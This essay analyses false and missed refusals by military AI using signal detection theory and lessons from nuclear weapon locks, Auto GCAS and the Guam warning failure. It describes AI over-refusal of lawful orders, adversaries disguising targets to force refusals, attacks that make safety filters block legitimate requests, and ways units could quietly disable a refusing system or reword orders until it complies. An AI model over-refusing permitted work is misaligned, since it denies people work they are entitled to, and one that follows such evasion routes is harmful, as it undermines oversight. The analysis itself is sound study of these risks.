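# When combat AI wrongly refuses lawful orders, and how an enemy could make it refuse

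## What refusal means for a military AI, and the two ways it can be wrong

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan strikes, and some weapons can find and follow a target without further human input. Some of these systems can also refuse to act. A chatbot for staff officers may refuse to answer a question, and engineers could build a missile that breaks off its attack when its camera detects a hospital. A machine that will not carry out an illegal attack could save civilian lives, but it can also stop a lawful attack if it misidentifies an ordinary target, or if an enemy has disguised a military target as something the law protects, such as an ambulance. It is still unclear how often this would happen, how serious the consequences would be, and whether guarding against it would leave real civilians worse off. Much of the evidence has to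 come from older or related cases.

Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, defines refusal by its purpose. A system refuses when, on its own, it rejects or departs from an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal. A missile whose motor fails has refused nothing. A chatbot that will not explain how to make mustard gas has. Holland Michel casts the net wide enough to take in failsafe mechanisms and self-destruct features, and observes that many people have endorsed machine refusal without noticing. Amnesty International, for instance, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon able to do so would trouble it less. (Holland Michel is warier, and doubts that a person whom a machine has stopped has complied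 with the law at all.)

A military AI's refusal capability is its ability to decline, abort or withhold an ordered action because it classifies the action as unlawful or otherwise forbidden. The main purpose is to keep the system's actions lawful. The system can wrongly refuse a lawful order (a false refusal) or carry out an order it should have refused (a missed refusal). A false refusal can happen without any malfunction, because the manufacturer's rules may forbid something that the law of war allows.

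### Where a refusal can sit

The language model that answers staff questions is the system furthest from firing a weapon. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), cites press reports that US forces relied on Anthropic's language model Claude in their operations in Iran. Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's military decision-making platform, where its tasks included intelligence assessments and strike planning. If a model in this role refuses a request, the officer sees the refusal on a screen and can rephrase the question, ask a colleague or open the manual.

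A decision-support tool is closer to the attack. It draws up or ranks possible targets, and it can refuse by attaching a warning to a target or leaving it off the list. An officer can dispute a warning, but a false refusal by omission may leave no trace, so nobody would know to dispute it.

The last system that can refuse an order is the weapon itself. Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, imagine a ballistic missile that makes its own legal assessment shortly before impact. If its sensors find the target next to a hospital, it withdraws or destroys itself. They compare it to a team on the ground that arrives to find the situation clearly different from the one its commanders had pictured. The team can radio back, but the missile's refusal is final unless it has a working data link and an operator who can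 respond in the seconds before impact.

### The law a refusal would serve

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight. Its basic rule is distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. This can depend on how the object is used, so a school with a mortar team in it may lose its protection. Civilians lose theirs for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera image alone therefore often can't establish protected status,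 the legal immunity from attack. Where doubt remains, the treaty presumes that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use.

Proportionality applies even when the target is a genuine military one. An attacker must hold back if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Grimal and Pollard cite, points out that the two have no common unit. A hospital next door does not by itself make an attack unlawful, so a simple weapon that aborted near every hospital would refuse some lawful attacks. Whether the attack is lawful depends on the expected damage and the target's military value. A missile's own sensors will not show that value, but Grimal and Pollard expect future systems to estimate it from live feeds covering the wider battlefield.

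The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive, which is the closest the treaty comes to an abort function. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards this duty and proportionality as customary law, binding on every state. Grimal and Pollard draw the strong conclusion from this duty that commanders will sometimes have to use AI that can run extra checks, and that such AI must be able to refuse.

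Human soldiers can also make both errors. A British soldier who disobeys a lawful command risks up to ten years in prison. Yet customary law obliges every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that a person of ordinary understanding would immediately recognise as criminal, and a soldier who obeys it is still responsible even though a superior gave it. In ICRC teaching material the duty is broader, and soldiers must refuse a command they believe to be unlawful. States also set different tests. Grimal and Pollard find a narrow one in American doctrine and a much wider one in Germany, where a soldier should not execute an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service. They expect each state to program its own version into its machines. They would also have a machine reject an order that complies with IHL if it detects human error behind the order, such as revenge.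 This would be a false refusal by design, because the order is lawful.

### Two errors and one threshold

Signal detection theory, the study of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains how the two errors are related. A system might combine everything it has about an order (images, radio signals, location data, the text of the order) into one score for how unlawful the order looks. Most lawful orders score low and most unlawful ones score high, but the ranges overlap, because a van full of fighters can look just like a van full of relatives. The designer has to pick a threshold above which the system refuses. Lowering it makes the system refuse more unlawful orders, but also more lawful ones. No threshold eliminates both errors while the scores overlap, and only better evidence, or better use of it, can reduce the overlap.

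The theory gives each of these things its own number. Let H be the share of unlawful orders that the system refuses and F the share of lawful orders that it refuses, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 90% is about 1.28). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The measure d′ is how well refusals separate unlawful orders from lawful ones, and c is the threshold for refusing. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds of order. The formulas for d′ and c assume that the scores for the two kinds of order follow bell curves of equal width.

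*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models. Its results suggest that instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses (c, which is lower when the model refuses more readily), rather than how well it distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones (d′). The study gave both kinds of request to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a user's question. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Spelling the instructions out and adding a fallback rule, such as to refuse when unsure, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed at about 2.4. d′ depended mainly on the model.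 The requests had nothing to do with targeting, and the three most advanced models were tested on no more than 30 each, so the figures will not transfer to a battlefield, though the pattern may well. An army that adds "obey the law of war" to a model's instructions should expect more refusals, but be less confident that the model will get better at choosing which orders to refuse.

A model's threshold for refusing can also shift without anyone intending it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that adding a blank image to a request is enough to shift it, even though the image adds no information. A low rate of missed refusals may also mean only that a model refuses very readily. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the information they receive is flawed. On that test, OpenAI's older GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals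 that were due, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

IHL does not settle how high a machine's threshold for refusing an order should be. The rule on doubt sets a low bar for holding fire, while the "manifestly unlawful" standard sets a high bar for disobeying an order. Both apply to a machine that can refuse, because it helps carry out the attacker's duty to verify targets and is also a subordinate under orders.

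### A thousand orders

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose commanders issue 1,000 strike orders, of which 10 are unlawful. The system refuses 9 of the 10 unlawful orders, but it also wrongly refuses 5% of the 990 lawful ones, or about 50. Although it handles at least 90% of each kind of order correctly, only 9 of its roughly 59 refusals, or about 15%, are right.

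The cause is that unlawful orders are rare in the example, a problem that people who build alarms for computer networks have known about for decades. Stefan Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when real intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. In a closely parallel example from University of Texas at Austin lecture slides on intrusion detection, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false. For half of the refusals in the strike example to be right, the system could wrongly refuse only 9 of the 990 lawful orders, or under 1%.

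A refusal that is right 15% of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance that the order was unlawful from 1% to about 15%. That is a very good reason for a lawyer to review the order, but a fairly weak one for a missile to self-destruct.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The example's rates give a d′ of about 2.9. At that d′, if the designer lowers the threshold until the system catches 99% of unlawful orders, it will also refuse about 27% of lawful ones, or some 270 orders. If the designer raises the threshold until the system refuses only 1% of lawful orders, about 10 of them, it will catch about 7 of the 10 unlawful orders. Better evidence that raised d′ to 4 would let the system catch about 95% of unlawful orders with the same 10 false refusals.

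Any choice of threshold also implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, even if nobody states it. Lowering the example's original threshold slightly would add roughly 58 false refusals for each extra unlawful order caught. A designer who keeps the original threshold has in effect decided that one missed refusal is about as bad as 58 false ones. That ratio may be right, far too low, or far too high, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

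### What the errors cost

Most obviously, a false refusal can mean losing the target. There may be only one chance in a month to strike a commander who changes houses every night. Troops who called for the strike stay exposed to whatever they wanted destroyed, and if that was a rocket launcher aimed at a town, civilians stay exposed. Even when a human overrules the refusal, doing so delays the strike. A missile that veers off or explodes short of the target also warns the enemy that someone has found their position.

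False refusals can also do harm through how people respond to them. A commander who still needs the target destroyed may turn to a weapon that cannot refuse, such as unguided artillery, which may harm nearby civilians more than the first weapon would have. Grimal and Pollard argue that passing over an available AI system for an alternative that does more harm to civilians would breach the duty of precautions, but a system that has just refused is not really available. False refusals also erode trust. According to the University of Texas slides, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector. In the strike example, more than five refusals in six are wrong, and an officer who has learned to override them will probably override the correct ones too, and so carry out unlawful attacks.

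When the AI fails to refuse an unlawful order, people whom the law protects die, or a district loses a clinic it depends on, and no later correction undoes the harm. Those who gave or carried out the order may face prosecution, and the attacker's side can lose the support of allies and the local population. A less obvious danger is that officers can mistake the AI's silence for approval. In the example, about 940 of the 941 orders that get through are lawful, so an officer who stops checking will be right almost every time and will see nothing to distinguish the unlawful order from the others.

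The consequences of these errors depend heavily on where the refusal happens. A false refusal may waste five minutes of a staff officer's time, but in the last seconds of a missile's flight it can lose both the target and the missile. So a refusal threshold that suits staff work may not suit a weapon.

### Adding an enemy

The errors so far have been accidental. If an enemy makes 200 of the 990 lawful targets look protected, and the disguise fools the system 80% of the time, the system wrongly refuses 160 lawful orders. It also wrongly refuses 5% of the other 790, which adds about 40.

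| | No deception | 200 lawful targets disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders refused | 9 | 9 |
| Unlawful orders carried out | 1 | 1 |
| Lawful orders refused | about 50 | about 200 |
| Lawful orders carried out | about 940 | about 790 |
| Share of refusals that are right | about 15% | about 4% |

The software and threshold are the same in both columns. The 5% was an average over lawful targets that nobody had set up to fool the camera, and it held only for targets of that kind. The number of false refusals is f × (990 − k) + s × k, where f is that ordinary rate, k is the number of targets the enemy disguises, and s is the disguise's success rate. A test without an enemy measures f but not s, and the enemy chooses k. Halving f to 2.5% would reduce the total only from about 200 to about 180.

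Deception could do more harm than the formula suggests. Accidental errors fall more or less at random across targets, whereas an enemy would use its disguises to protect the headquarters and the air defences. If one kind of disguise turns missiles away, the enemy's troops will use it again, and it will tend to work on every missile that runs the same software. Commercial AI offers a precedent for the gap between the two rates. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that an adversary could make a safety filter then in use block over 97% of legitimate requests, though the same kind of attack succeeded less than 16% of the time against GPT-4o.

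A refusal capability adds to a system's attack surface, the set of points at which an enemy can influence the system to its own advantage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In slides on the subject, Vassilev separates attacks that make a model's output incorrect from attacks that deny people timely and reliable use of it. A forced false refusal does both, because the incorrect output takes the weapon out of action.

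The natural response is hardening, which means changing the system so that false signs of protection are less likely to stop it. Vassilev warns that no one can maximise both accuracy and resistance to attack, and the example shows how large the trade-off can be. Suppose the operators raise the threshold for refusal until the disguise works 20% of the time instead of 80%. A disguise that good scores nearly as high as genuinely protected targets, so the higher threshold also makes the system miss many of those targets. If the disguised targets' scores follow the same bell curve as the rest, the hardened system would refuse only 3 or 4 of the 10 unlawful orders, down from 9.

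## Nuclear weapon locks and the always/never dilemma

Since the 1940s, the United States has had to balance two similar errors in its nuclear forces. To deter an enemy, a nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use, even after a surprise attack. It must also never go off by accident or on anyone else's orders. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, gave this problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Many measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third demand, from civilian leaders, for far tighter control over these weapons than over any others.

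Early nuclear weapons had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. At first, the U.S. government kept them in civilian custody. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how President Harry Truman refused in 1948 to hand the stockpile to the military because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. But bombs in civilian storage took time to reach bombers, and during the Cold War the government moved weapons out to the forces, including to allied bases in Europe.

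By 1960 American control over some of those weapons was weak. Members of Congress inspected NATO bases late that year. One of them, Chet Holifield, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that in practice the allies held the weapons and the United States had "just a token custody". The visitors worried about sabotage and about an ally's officers seizing a weapon in a revolt. Harold Agnew, a scientist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands.

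### Kennedy's order and the generals' objection

Agnew's idea became the permissive action link (PAL). *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear weapons handbook, defines a PAL as a device in or on a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. In the first models for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, an electromechanical switch had to receive a preset number before the weapon would operate. For bombs that were hard to refit, the engineers planned a mechanical combination lock over the arming plug's socket.

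President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon in or bound for NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things such a lock might do: stop a lone psychotic, satisfy the legal requirement of US control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a weapon useless to whoever seized it. Wiesner expected the available hardware to be "probably decisive" against the psychotic and to deter the troops, but making a seized weapon useless would need further development.

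The armed forces feared that a lock might block a proper launch. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee in September 1962 that the locks had their uses, but that a device rushed into service could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code, troops would be unable to use their weapons. Holifield had reason to take this seriously, because inspectors had found that one base's link to the allied commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

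In his memo to Kennedy, Wiesner had already acknowledged that a weapon would stay locked if the number failed to arrive. But he noted that any central control depends on getting a "go" message through, and the number could travel the same way. If circumstances demanded it, headquarters could release the number early to the American custodian in the field. He admitted that this would return both control and readiness to their old levels.

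Presidents had made a similar concession higher in the chain of command. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, as many as seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons under set conditions, in case an attack killed the president or cut communications. Feaver and Geers point out that this works only if such a commander has everything needed to give a valid launch order, including any codes. That commander could then also make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below them.

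### The Minuteman dispute

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force keeps in silos in the United States. In August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding on locks for it, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Minuteman later got a coded panel, and people have long disagreed about what the crews did with it.

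Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to all zeros. The launch checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero. In Blair's account, SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, believed he had personally seen to the installation of working locks, and was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about the zeros.

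A committee of the House of Representatives later asked the military whether this was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile). A missile must be enabled before it will respond to a launch command.

Blair (2015) responded with documents. In the technical manual of June 1973 he found a picture of the launch enable panel with its eight thumbwheels at zero, and the instruction that "under normal conditions" they stay there. On its own this proves little, since the thumbwheels have to be left at some setting, and the manual of March 1978 also gives a normal one (a row of P7s). The launch checklists are stronger evidence. In 1978 a crew member had to insert an unlock code before turning the enable switch. Blair reports that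 the 1973 version had no step for entering a code before the crew turned the switch.

The strongest evidence comes from SAC's own history for 1977, since declassified. It describes Rivet Save, a program to let one member of a two-person crew sleep on duty. To make that safe, SAC decided to end the "independent launch capability" of each launch control center (LCC) by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC". A new panel would enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order. The code must have been in the centers before SAC removed it in 1977.

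These records, which Blair quotes at length, show that before the 1977 change a crew needed no code from outside to enable its missiles. By Blair's account, the military's reply to Congress left out this change and described the outside code as if crews had needed it throughout the 1970s. If so, the reply was misleading. It is harder to tell whether its sentence about the eight zeros was false. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the real code may have been inside the equipment, and the zeros may have been the setting that let it through. In that case, the Air Force could truthfully deny that the zeros were a code, and Blair could still be right that they locked nothing.

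SAC's motive is also disputed. None of the documents in Blair's reply records a decision to defeat the lock, so that part of the story rests on his testimony. Bellovin (2025) adds a political reason in *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. He writes that senior generals thought Kennedy was too young and too liberal, and saw his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them.

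Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, also separates two devices that Blair's essay treats as one. The PALs on weapons abroad were there in case a host country or an invading army got hold of them. The coded switches on missiles at home were meant to restrain the American launch crews. The Department of Defense still makes this distinction, listing the code that missile crews must receive from outside under "system coded control" and PALs under a separate heading. So the zeros do not show that anyone disabled the locks Kennedy ordered for Europe. Dialing the zeros was also not enough to launch a missile. Crews still had to verify a coded order and open a locked safe, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes for a later model, and two people had to turn keys placed several meters apart.

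### Safeguards that stay installed but do nothing

Even the two-key rule was weaker than it looked. Bellovin has read that launch officers kept discovering that one person could turn both keys by fastening a spoon to one, tying a string to the spoon, and pulling the string while turning the other. Blair adds that crew members had long slept on duty despite the rule that two people watch each other, and that the Air Force ignored this. People responsible for making a weapon work can defeat a safeguard while leaving it in place, and their superiors may not find out for years.

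Before the 1977 change, Blair had been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks to guard against terrorists, and Bellovin credits him with getting real codes into use. SAC's history gives a more mundane reason: crews needed rest. Blair traces that need to a wish to save money by using fewer crews, who would then be on alert more often. The two explanations are compatible, but SAC adopted the stronger lock when it solved one of SAC's own problems.

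A refusing AI would be easier to neutralize than a panel of thumbwheels. A unit could raise the threshold for refusal until the system almost never refused, load an empty list of protected sites, or add a standing instruction that a lawyer has already approved every order. The contract and technical description would still list the refusal capability, so officials could truthfully tell a defense minister that the weapon had it. To find out whether it works, inspectors would have to take systems from the field, leave the units' settings unchanged, and give the systems orders they should refuse.

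### How far the comparison with AI holds

When an AI can refuse orders, a false refusal breaks the "always" half of the dilemma and a missed refusal breaks the "never" half.

Most writing that applies the always/never dilemma to AI is about nuclear command. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that safeguards against accidental or rogue launches can make an authorized launch harder. He added that AI used well might help with both problems, for instance by giving leaders more reliable warning and more time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also suggests that AI could strengthen human control in suitable settings. It counts an application as lower-risk if, among other things, the stakes are minimal, people have time to review the output, and there are clear criteria for judging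 it. An AI that helps guard a weapons store might come close to meeting these three conditions, but a missile that has seconds to decide whether a strike is lawful meets none of them.

A lock also differs from a refusing AI in that it checks only whether an order carries the right authorization. If a president orders an unlawful strike and sends the correct code, the weapon unlocks. A refusing AI assesses what the order would do, so it might reject that strike no matter who ordered it. The president has a reason to keep a lock working because it enforces presidential control over the crews. An AI that judges the content of orders can obstruct everyone from the crew to the president, and in a war all of them might prefer to do without it. Such an AI is also hard to reconcile with civilian control unless elected leaders write the rules it applies and can change them.

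A code also has a right answer, and engineers can choose a signal that resembles nothing else the weapon will meet. The Department of Defense describes switches called stronglinks, which connect the firing system only when they receive one particular pattern of long and short pulses. Designers check each pattern against natural signals such as lightning, and keep the chance that nature will trigger the switch far below one in a million. Designers of a combat AI can't choose how a van full of fighters looks, and two competent lawyers can disagree about whether the same strike is proportionate. The "always" and "never" requirements therefore conflict for different reasons in the two systems. The difficulty with a lock is mostly getting the right code to the right place in time, so better communications help a great deal. An AI that can refuse orders may receive one perfectly and still misjudge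 it.

Scharre's main example shows why judging content still has value. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction to his superiors. A lock guards against people who lack authority, so it would not have protected against a false alarm that reached people who had it. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have considered the wider context as Petrov did. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models seem able to reason about context and stakes. Both points matter for an AI that can refuse orders, because it would have to question orders that rest on bad information without also questioning those that rest on good information.

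An enemy cannot make a lock withhold a nuclear weapon by changing how the target looks. Some nuclear weapons use sensors before they arm, but these measure the weapon's own flight. A warhead may wait, for example, until it has detected the acceleration of a launch, which nobody on the ground at the target can fake. Locks are still vulnerable through the headquarters that hold the codes and the links that carry them, as Lemnitzer pointed out in 1962. However, an enemy would have to destroy or jam these, and the other side defends them and can duplicate them. Deceiving an AI into refusing may be easier, since the enemy may only have to repaint a roof it already owns.

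The remedy for a lock that might block a valid launch was to let someone closer to the weapon open it. The equivalent for an AI that refuses orders is a human override. An override works just as well against a correct refusal, and Feaver and Geers found the same weakness in advance launch authority. Troops would also use an override much more often with conventional weapons. Feaver and Geers caution that the dilemma does not apply neatly even to cyber conflict, where attacks are constant, whereas the United States has prepared for nuclear war since 1945 without fighting one. No Minuteman crew ever lost a target because of its lock, but a unit in a long war might see its AI refuse lawful orders every week and would have a far more pressing reason to switch the refusal function off.

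## Ground-collision warnings in aircraft and what false alarms do to trust

Fighter pilots' experience is a better guide than nuclear locks to how people treat a safety device that interrupts them at work, because the locks almost never had to stop anyone. Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. It overrules a trained officer in the middle of a mission, though it does not judge whether an order is lawful. Many pilots who at first disliked the idea now accept it.

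The system is meant to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The pilot has lost track of which way is up, is concentrating on something else, or has fainted in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, cites Air Force figures showing that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

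Warnings alone had not solved the problem of ground collisions. Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (2014) that terrain warnings greatly reduced these accidents in aviation generally, but gave so many nuisance alarms (warnings that the user judges unnecessary) that some pilots turned them off. A warning also cannot help an unconscious pilot. A Pentagon study of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the crash rate had not changed, despite all the warning systems the services had added.

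### Waiting until a good pilot would have acted

Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a stored digital terrain map. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, draws a profile of the nearby ground from the map, and compares the two. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

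The hard part was deciding how late the system should act. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled them out of an attack run would be worse than having no system. So the engineers measured what pilots considered too early. Test pilots flew towards terrain at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. According to Niedober and colleagues, a single rule fitted the results fairly well. A recovery did not count as a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull would still clear the ground.

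The engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. If the system acts before the interval starts, it annoys the pilot, and if it acts after the interval ends, the aircraft hits the ground. Those 1.5 seconds have to cover every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted flight path. At 250 metres per second, a plausible speed for a fighter, the aircraft covers 375 metres in that time. Earlier designers had tried to define a nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly because a height that is ample in level flight may be far too little in a steep dive.

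Timing is only half of it. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, give the requirement a mathematical form. If h_a(t) is the aircraft's altitude at time t, h_g(t) is the height of the terrain, and h_b is a chosen safety buffer, then during the recovery

min |h_a(t) − h_g(t)| = h_b

and at least one control must be at its permitted limit until the closest approach. The aircraft therefore comes exactly as near to the ground as the buffer allows. A gentle recovery would count as a nuisance even if it worked, because the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder. Altunkaya and Özkol tested their own design in 850 simulated dives, and it avoided the ground in 849 of them without any nuisance activations.

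Signal detection theory helps explain why the 1.5-second rule works so well. Ten seconds from the ground, an attacking pilot and a pilot who has fainted may be on the same path, and no threshold could separate them reliably. By the last second and a half, the attacking pilot has normally pulled up, so almost anyone still descending is in trouble. Making the system wait gave it better evidence (a higher d′), so the engineers could reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

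The design rules required the system first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not to impede the mission, and only then to avoid collisions. Ranking collision avoidance last sacrificed little protection, since the designers still aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash on record. The order also made sense because the pilot can switch the system off, so a more cautious version might have prevented fewer crashes in service even if it prevented more in a simulator.

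### What the pilots trusted

Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports that the test programme that ended in 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. In one of the early saves in service, on 5 May 2016, a student pilot training over the American Southwest blacked out in a turn. The student woke to hear the instructor repeating "recover" over the radio and to see the ground coming up fast. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the jet had already begun rolling itself upright, and the student then pulled up as well.

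Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same numbers as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy is to put it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Air forces do not buy such a system for combat aircraft unless they believe pilots will leave it on.

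Pilots at first did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US federal employees. It says the first life saved, only weeks after installation, changed many minds.

The Air Force and NASA wanted to know why pilots trusted the system. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in test flights, and that it pulled up just as the Air Force had trained them to. A pair of arrowheads on the pilot's display also helped, because they move together as the aircraft nears the point of recovery and let the pilot see an intervention coming.

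*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that pilots said the ground-collision system does not act sooner than they would. They also trusted it more because they knew and respected the people who had built it. When Niedober and colleagues compared pilots with engineers on a ten-point scale of automation, 65% of the pilots chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. So most of them did not insist on approving the system's action first, provided it intervened only when it had to.

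The researchers interviewed small groups of test pilots who had worked with the system, some for years, and ordinary squadron pilots might feel differently. The researchers were also close to the system. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of all three case studies, had spent years raising support for it, and a colleague quoted by the awards programme called him "a traveling salesman" for it. The interviews are good evidence of what these pilots cared about, but weaker evidence of how much pilots in general trust the system.

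Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect it to save them will fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can get. Officers could misuse an AI that refuses orders in a similar way. A display showing how close an order is to being refused builds trust, but it also lets an officer reword the order until the AI accepts it.

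Koltai and colleagues also found an obstacle unrelated to engineering. Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash, and safety systems tended to rank below combat systems for funding. The system's backers therefore presented it as a way to improve combat as well as safety. Anyone trying to add a refusal capability to a weapon will probably meet the same attitude, since commanders may feel that good officers don't give unlawful orders. A system that also refused to fire on friendly troops would win support much more easily.

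### Korean Air flight 801

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, dealt with nuisance alarms on Guam very differently. In the early hours of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul was approaching the island's airport while the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. The crew therefore had to descend in steps and check their altitude at each one. The aircraft went too low and hit Nimitz Hill about three nautical miles short of the runway. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* records that 228 of the 254 people on board died.

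Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system. Software on the ground compared each aircraft's reported altitude with the terrain beneath it and alerted the controller, who could then radio the crew. It gave no alert that night. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, people had complained about its frequent false alarms, and a software change meant to fix this had made it useless. The change suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar site, according to the accident report, so the system covered only a ring one nautical mile wide over the sea.

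The NTSB, the federal board that investigates American air accidents, mainly blamed the captain for failing to brief and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members for failing to check what he was doing. It found that the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. It also named the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning system as a contributing factor. The board's reconstruction showed that a working system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact. The board judged that this would have been enough time for the controller to pass on the warning and for the crew to act on it (findings reprinted in FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022).

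Like the Minuteman codes, the warning system at Guam officially remained in place for years after someone had made it useless. An FAA evaluation of the facility in 1995 noted that the warning was inhibited, but nobody followed up, and the board called the agency's quality assurance for the system inadequate.

Both sets of engineers had to deal with complaints about false alarms. The Auto GCAS team looked for the point at which a dive stops being normal, and removed the false alarms without losing many true ones. The engineers on Guam removed them by switching off the warning over all the high ground an arriving aircraft could hit. An army frustrated by its AI's mistaken refusals might do the same, because this fix needs no research and does stop the false alarms. For example, it could prevent the system from refusing orders anywhere in a city because the system kept mistaking ordinary buildings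 there for clinics.

### Does crying wolf make people ignore the real thing?

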